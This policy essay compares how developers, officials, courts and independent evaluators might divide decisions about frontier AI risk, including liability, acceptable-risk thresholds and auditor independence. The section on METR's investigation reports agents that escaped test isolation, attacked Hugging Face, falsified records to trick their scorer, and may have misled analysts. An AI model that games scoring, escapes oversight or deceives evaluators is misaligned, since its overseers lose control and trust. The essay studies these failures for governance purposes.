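Isakov and her colleagues based *R* on the death and disability each disease causes and *A* on the typical harm from side effects. They also let the number of patients in the trial vary. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

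So the convention is far too strict for one disease and slightly too lax for another. Fear of blame alone should have made it too strict for both. The bigger fault is using one threshold for very different stakes. In practice, the FDA is more flexible. It often wants two successful trials, and it accepts weaker evidence for deadly diseases.

AI regulators could also be stricter when the stakes are higher, but they can't copy the calculation. The percentages in the table depend on trials that give a drug to some patients and not to others, and regulators can't run a similar trial by giving a model to a random half of potential attackers. Testers can repeat a hacking exercise thousands of times, but this only measures the model's abilities, so officials still have to guess how attackers will use the model. Two officials could follow the same method, guess different probabilities and reach opposite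 decisions, which leaves more room for political bias than in medicine.

The harm from AI may also fall on people who never use it. A patient with pancreatic cancer can sensibly accept an unproven drug, because they bear the side effects and get any benefit. If a powerful AI model is released, a software company that wants it benefits, but hackers may use it to attack an unrelated hospital. The company's willingness to take the risk is therefore a poor guide to how strict the rules should be. Some benefits also reach non-users, for instance when defenders use AI to repair software that everyone relies on.

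The blame officials face may also depend on whether a model has been released. A model they hold back before release has no users to complain, as with a delayed drug. Fable 5 had users when the government suspended it, and they objected at once. Officials who fear blame will probably be too strict before a release and too reluctant to withdraw a model afterwards.

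## Who answers for a wrong decision and who may set acceptable risk

Officials who fear blame may be too cautious, but how much they have to fear depends on what happens to them after a mistake. Developers face different consequences, and neither group bears all the harm that results from being too cautious or not cautious enough.

| | After a missed danger | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lawsuits, investigations, customers who leave | Lost sales |
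| Official | Hearings, dismissal, perhaps a lost election | Court review, if someone sues |

### After a missed danger

OpenAI missed the danger that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. It had treated its test environment as secure enough for the agents that escaped from it. There are no reports that anyone was hurt.

State attorneys general reacted quickly. Voters elect most of them, so they have a political reason to pursue a company that has alarmed the public. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November.

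Private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over other harms. More than 30 suits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss similar claims about a 2025 shooting in Florida, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

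None of this has visibly hurt OpenAI's finances, since it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation in the month California sued. Courts may still make OpenAI pay, but probably not soon. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000 and later relied on public nuisance, one of the doctrines California is now using. The makers didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million. An executive who approves a release today may have left long before the company pays for a mistake.

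A board can act faster. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. That outcome gives directors who want to stop a release a reason to hesitate.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a named person should be responsible for every consequential decision about a frontier model. Before anyone acts, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, and whether it could still reverse the decision. The paper points out that a record only makes people explain themselves, while accountability also requires the explanation to have consequences. It would judge the decision rather than its outcome, so someone who disclosed the evidence and answered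 every warning in writing could defend a release that went badly. Judging only by outcomes would reward people for refusing anything doubtful, just as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

Officials may face hearings after they miss a danger, but the US government rarely has to compensate the victims. After a fatal fire aboard a Boeing 707 that federal regulators had certified, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the airline and the victims' families could not sue the government for negligence. The law protects policy judgements, such as how closely to check a manufacturer's work. An agency that approved an AI model after a limited review would probably have the same protection.

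Government approval can also protect the company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device bars most state-law claims that the device's design was unsafe. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI, victims might have nobody to sue.

Voters can remove politicians, but an election is a poor way to judge a single decision. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress in November. That result doesn't show what voters thought of any particular model or review.

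### After a false alarm

A developer that holds back a safe model loses sales, but its customers normally have no legal right to a product it never released.

A government that restricts a safe model may have to defend its decision in court. Normally a company can ask a US court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, and the agency has to show that it considered the relevant evidence and explain its reasoning. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from this kind of review, so a challenger has to argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Either is harder to prove than a weak explanation. Anthropic's objection that the June directive gave no specific reasons is therefore more serious, because a court might not be able to demand them later.

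Courts also treat wrongly blocking a model differently from wrongly allowing one. A developer can challenge an order to stop, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to do nothing. Death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the court left the choice to the agency. Someone who sued officials for not blocking an AI model would probably lose for the same reason. The threat of litigation therefore pushes officials towards permissiveness. Fear of a disaster pushes them the other way, and it isn't clear which is stronger for AI.

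Developers can also challenge the rules. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, is fighting a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that it violates the company's freedom of speech. A district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and the company appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Legal experts worry that the appeal could undermine disclosure laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. If it did, outsiders would have less evidence for holding a developer responsible.

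### Two lawsuits over the development of AI

California is the first state to sue OpenAI over the attacks its agents carried out. It accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had publicly disclosed (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

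Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's unfair-competition law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted eighty incidents, but $25 billion if it counted ten million people who had seen a misleading statement.

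The suit could discourage AI companies from looking for incidents and disclosing them. California drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, and OpenAI had promised in September to report incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds gives plaintiffs more evidence than one that never looks. Subpoenas reduce this problem only for incidents the company has noticed. California also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions.

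Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, brought a much broader suit on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They ask for an immediate ban on each company developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The nonprofits cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

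Private plaintiffs suing under the unfair-competition law must show they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms these models could cause. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, so this part of the case is plausible. The nonprofits will find it much harder to persuade a judge to stop five companies over harms that mostly haven't happened.

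The ban would also be a crude way to limit risk. It would block a new model that was slightly more capable and much safer, but leave the current models in use. Each company would have a different limit, and the ban wouldn't cover developers outside the case.

Both cases were only weeks old in early December, and there was no public report of a ruling on the claims in either. An older case raises the same question. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked for an order against developing new models without outside oversight. Florida's attorney general argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge had not decided by mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). If a judge grants any of these orders, a court will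 be limiting AI development in ways that Congress has not.

### Shavell's four conditions

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens and leaves the company to choose its precautions. Regulation sets the precautions in advance. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four conditions that determine which works better. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment usually need regulation. His conditions apply to frontier models as follows:

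1. Liability works better when companies understand the risk better than officials do. Developers usually know more about their models, so this favours liability, though less so when the danger depends on attackers whom only intelligence agencies watch.
2. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do. This applies to the worst AI disasters.
3. Regulation also works better when a company might escape being sued. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model, the victims may never learn which model it was.
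4. Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. This matters less for frontier models, because there are only about five developers and reviewing all their releases might cost $10 million to $28 million a year.

Liability is probably adequate when a coding agent deletes a customer's files, because the customer knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. It is much less adequate when a model helps someone make a pathogen.

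### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a developer's model might cause $100 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would reduce the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million, to society, so the developer should take it. But if the developer can pay at most $20 billion, the precaution saves it only 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million. A developer that cares only about profit will skip the precaution, even if it knows the risk exactly and expects to lose in court.

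If the victims have only a one in four chance of tracing the harm to the developer, the precaution is worth $5 million to it. Higher damages would not raise that figure, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has.

OpenAI's valuation is far above $100 billion, but a company's value could collapse if its model caused such a disaster. Some disasters would also cost much more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, nearly 13 times OpenAI's valuation.

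Insurance would help only partly. A developer that can lose at most $20 billion has little reason to insure against the other $80 billion of a $100 billion loss, because it would never have to pay that part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would have its own reason to check their precautions. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told US regulators in November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

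If a government charged developers for the risk in advance, they wouldn't need to pay for the disaster itself. In the example, it could charge $100 million more for deploying the model without the precaution, and the developer would then be willing to spend $30 million on the precaution. But someone first has to estimate the 0.1 percentage point difference in risk. If officials can't do that, they can't set the right charge, and they will also struggle to decide which precautions to require.

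Requiring precautions can waste money too. If another developer's model could do at most $5 billion of harm, the same precaution would be worth only $5 million, and a rule that applied to everyone would waste $25 million. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) models this problem. A regulator who can't tell companies apart sets one standard, which is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Combining regulation with liability is usually best. The rule sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. The minimum can then be somewhat lower than it would be without liability. But if companies can pay very little, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and precautions depend entirely on the rule.

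### Whose values set the threshold

Being able to pay for every disaster would not give a developer the right to decide how much danger other people should face. The argument for letting a public authority decide starts from the limits of expertise.

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg described questions that people can ask of science but can't answer with it. He calculated that detecting the effect of a very small dose of radiation on mutation rates would take about 8 billion mice. To measure the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Other questions are beyond science because they are about values. Weinberg thought that scientists should make clear where their knowledge ends, and that the public has a right to take part in the debate beyond that point.

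Frontier models raise both kinds of question. How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, and nobody can release a new model a thousand times to measure how likely it is to contribute to mass deaths.

Philosophers disagree about how far experts can separate estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. For AI, Jeffrey's view would mean that the developer estimates the chance that a model is unsafe and a public authority decides how high a chance is acceptable.

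Heather Douglas identified a problem with this division in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed studies of the chemical dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Researchers have to classify such borderline cases before they can calculate any probability, and either choice makes one kind of error more likely. A developer faces the same choice when it decides whether an ambiguous test transcript counts as a successful attack. So a public authority that sets the cut-off also needs some say in how the developer classifies test results.

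Consent also matters. Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. He inferred this from historical death rates, which show what people have put up with, not necessarily what they would have agreed to. The distinction is still important for AI, because a company that adopts a new model chooses its risks, whereas the patients of a hospital that hackers attack with that model do not.

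Governments have set thresholds for imposed risks before. In 1987, after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, Britain's safety regulator was told to publish which risks it considered tolerable. Its later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Health and Safety Executive, 2001), proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, counts more than 50 deaths from a single incident as severe harm but sets no limit on the probability of such harm. Britain's limit is useful partly because engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will fail. AI developers can't yet produce comparable estimates, but a published limit would at least let outsiders argue about whether it is too high.

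### Objections to the democratic argument

Elected governments also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. They build motorways, license pesticides and keep nuclear weapons, often against the wishes of a large minority. Requiring everyone's consent would make almost any activity impossible, including driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) suggested a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

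A developer could try to pass Hansson's test without any government by showing that its model helps to protect the hospital's computers as well as endangering them. But the test is harder to pass if the developer keeps the profits and couldn't compensate the victims of a disaster, so a company that can't pay for the harm also has a weaker claim to set the threshold.

The objection is stronger against secret government decisions. Voters can't judge a standard they can't read, and the officials who apply it are mostly unelected. The democratic argument strongly supports a threshold that a legislature debates, publishes and can change, but it gives much less support to the NSA's classified benchmarks or an unexplained directive, even if the officials behind them are well informed.

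The American government has a weaker claim to decide what risks are acceptable for people abroad. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States and has no say in American elections, yet a model that government allows could harm them. Foreign governments can restrict the model in their own countries, but that won't stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack them. This doesn't strengthen the developer's claim, because people abroad can't vote out its directors either.

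A developer may still set stricter limits on its own product. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it imposed no new danger on anyone, and nobody else had a right to the model. This is less clear if withholding a model leaves defenders unable to repair software that attackers can already exploit, or if only one company has the tool they need. Even then, a government that forced a release would have to take responsibility for the risk. Outside such emergencies, it makes sense for a public authority to set the maximum acceptable risk and for developers to be free to stay below it.

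### Polls on whom to trust

Americans don't have much faith in either side. In an August 2024 survey, published in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

These figures don't show that people would rather leave decisions to companies. The difference is small, and the questions measure different things. "Effectively" is mostly about competence and "responsibly" is mostly about motives, so someone could think officials are well-meaning but incompetent and companies are the opposite. In the same survey, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more worried that it would go too far. Many people apparently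 want the government to regulate AI more, even though they doubt it can do so effectively.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The question mentioned a delay, but not its length or what people would lose. Support might well have been lower if the question had mentioned a delayed cancer treatment or China taking the lead.

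Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. This supports the objection about people abroad. In the United States, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust their country to regulate AI effectively, so the answers may partly reflect who was president.

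All three surveys came before the suspension of Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed. A poll can show whether the public would accept an arrangement, but not whether a particular model is safe or whether a majority has the right to impose a risk on everyone else.

None of these questions covered how people would weigh one mistake against the other. A pollster could ask how many safe models people would accept restricting to stop one dangerous one. Officials could then base their cut-off for restricting a model on the typical answer. They would still need experts to estimate the chance that the model is unsafe. People who had given a lower answer would also have to accept a stricter rule than they wanted.

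## Independent evaluators as a third party

A legislature can set the acceptable-risk threshold, but someone has to estimate whether a particular model exceeds it. Developers have a commercial interest in the estimate, and officials usually know less about the model and have interests of their own. An independent evaluator, which is neither the developer nor the government, might know nearly as much as the developer without gaining anything from a release.

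The delegation formula gives a rough idea of how independent an evaluator would have to be. The government in the earlier example had an expected loss of 0.03, so an evaluator with an average squared error of 0.01 would do better if its bias was below about 0.14. Its bias will depend largely on who chooses it, who pays it and who can dismiss it.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

An evaluator tests a model by running its own experiments on it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way before OpenAI released it.

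An auditor checks what the company did and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it relied mostly on evidence Anthropic supplied, such as test results and observations of models already in use. Some work combines auditing with the evaluator's own testing. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

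A certifier declares that a model or a company meets a standard. Certification works well if the standard is specific enough that two certifiers would nearly always agree, but AI has few standards like that. For example, under the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry, a certifier would have to decide what counts as a "strong argument" that a model is safe, which would in effect set the acceptable level of risk.

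### Three proposals

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that everyone at the frontier of AI agreed by July 2026 that third parties should test models. The main proposals differ on who would employ the testers and how much power they would have.

Dean Ball, who opposes government licensing of models, described an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless or deceitful, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

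Ball wants certifiers to compete so that they find better and cheaper ways to measure risk. But they could also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if officials could recognise it, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme is meant to spare them.

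*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors answer to the government, while Anthropic chose its own evaluators.

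The first was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

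Accounting shows why some people worry about evaluators that have other business with the developers they evaluate. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Nobody can prove that the extra fees made Andersen lenient, but Congress later barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit.

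Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better. In October it gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools, broadly like those its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR can publicly object if it thinks the cuts go too far. But METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

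In July, Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, proposed a single standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). They would fund the body, which could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if it found major risks, as The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar under the SEC, according to Fortune (2026).

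A single body would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, but it could still become lenient with all of them because they would jointly fund it. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, objects that developers would have too much influence over how the body is run. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes a similar point about another company proposal and recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards.

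### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the most polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured what came out of its chimneys and drains.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator for two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system, which worked like this:

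1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The old system had been almost useless. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if all the reported violations were real, a plant that passed had only a 44% chance of obeying the limit, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random.

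Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, about 80% of the plants that passed would actually have been within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. So the main problem was the auditors' incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent people.

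Emissions at the plants also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator tended to punish only extreme violations, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on each other. Random assignment and central payment removed the reward for leniency, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still have saved effort by inventing plausible numbers, which the repeat measurements made risky. Honest reports would probably not have reduced pollution much if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

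None of the AI proposals has all of these features.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who re-checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | Not the plant | Independent engineers |
| Ball's certifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The developer, by switching, or the government | The government, in periodic audits |
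| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody so far |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | Anthropic, by ending access | Nobody so far |
| Hassabis's body | The body itself | All developers jointly | No single developer, once testing is compulsory | Possibly the SEC |

Hassabis's proposal comes closest on payment, and Ball's comes closest on re-checking. Embedded evaluators have the best access, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, and nobody has to act on what the evaluators find. Amodei seems to accept that this isn't enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called in June for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block models, and in November he included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation.

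Random assignment would work even with very few evaluators. A developer might guess which one was coming next, but it couldn't reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again. But evaluators need months to learn how a company works, and frequent changes would waste that knowledge.

Re-checking an evaluator's work is harder in AI than in pollution auditing. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an AI model's safeguard is strong enough. A second team could still repeat a sample of the tests and check whether the first team graded the transcripts correctly.

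### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed example so far of what an independent evaluator can add.

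Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI shared a much larger set, for a total of about 1,300. METR then took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that sent it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check mattered because a company can mislead an auditor by choosing which evidence to share.

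The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR found that most were looking for information about how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were probably impossible under the rules. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but their reasoning showed that they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they got them.

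Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined it to help the group. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and over 90% of them took part. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, and each false record was a small test of a technique for deceiving the scorer. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

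These findings matter for judging the models' risk. OpenAI could have reduced the danger by storing the solutions more securely if the agents had only been trying to get them. But agents that will attack an outside company to get a better score may do so in other tests too, so OpenAI would also have to change how it trains and tests them.

But METR could not say whether OpenAI's models were safe to keep using. It had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates to be covered, which excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had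 deactivated it.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the attacking agents were running on the same model. METR caught the copies doing the analysis making mistakes, and couldn't rule out that some had deliberately misled it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. One noted cut was information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which could help explain the attack.

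### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

Even a team of six can deter dishonesty by checking results at random. Suppose a developer misreports ten of 200 test results and the team re-checks 30 that the developer can't predict. The chance of finding at least one false result is about 81%. If the developer has instead overlooked a danger in just one of the 200 tests, the chance of finding it is only 15%. The team is therefore much better placed to check the developer's honesty than to find everything the developer has missed.

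More money should eventually bring in more evaluators. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a bill requiring outside verification would create a market for it and attract engineers and auditors. In the short term, though, evaluators will have to compete with developers and governments for the same small group of experts.

### No security clearances

Most private evaluators can't see secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model, or classified details of weapons. Governments could give some of them clearances, as they do for defence contractors. But people with clearances often have to let officials review what they publish, which would weaken one of the main reasons for having an independent evaluator. It seems better to leave classified tests to government bodies such as CAISI, and for private evaluators to concentrate on questions that need little secret information, such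 as whether a developer's agents obey instructions and whether the company keeps its promises.

### Dependence on developers

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still want to be invited back. To its credit, METR discloses that it worried about discouraging companies from letting outsiders investigate, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A consulting firm with a large contract probably feels this pressure more than a careful nonprofit like METR does.

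Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after publicly endorsing editorial independence, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI denies wanting to approve whole reports. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

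Evaluators depend on the developer's employees too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A legal right of access, with protection for employees who answer questions, would make evaluators less dependent on goodwill.

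### Nobody elected them

Evaluators have no better claim than developers to decide how much danger the public should accept. They may also have a bias of their own, because people who choose this work are probably more worried about AI than the average voter.

This objection is strongest against Ball's certifiers and Hassabis's standards body, which would write standards and so partly decide how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could answer much of the objection by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and requiring the standards to follow it. The objection is weaker against an evaluator that only reports what it found, what it could not check and how likely it thinks serious harm is. Crash investigators are also unelected, but voters can read their reports and blame officials who ignore the findings.

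## Legal designs for dividing the decision

Officials and developers can both ignore an evaluator's report unless a law requires someone to act on it. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires anyone to judge a frontier model's risks before its release, and the government's review under the June executive order is voluntary. A few states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed many more. The table compares eight arrangements.

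| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sets the threshold | Who can block a model | Who must prove what | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer, with an outside auditor | Developer | Developer | Nobody has to prove anything to the government | The developer can release anyway |
| California and New York laws | Developer | Developer, in its published framework | Developer | The state, that the developer broke its framework or misled people | There is no review to wait for |
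| EU AI Act | Developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | Developer, but the AI Office can disagree | European Commission | The developer, that it has dealt with the risk; the Commission, a serious concern | The model stays on the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer and a licensed verifier | Congress, in general words | Commerce secretary | The secretary, an imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses and the model returns |
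| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | NSA, in effect | The developer, that it has followed the recommendations | The developer may deploy |
| Senate draft | In dispute | In negotiation | The government | A company that objects would have to go to court | In negotiation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No required tests | Congress, by defining covered incidents | Homeland Security | The department, that a covered incident happened | The model stays in service |
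| Anthropic's draft | Developer and registered evaluators | Congress, in numbers | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce, a near-term risk of mass harm | The model stays in service |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these models since August 2026. The last five rows list only proposals.

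### The White House Accord

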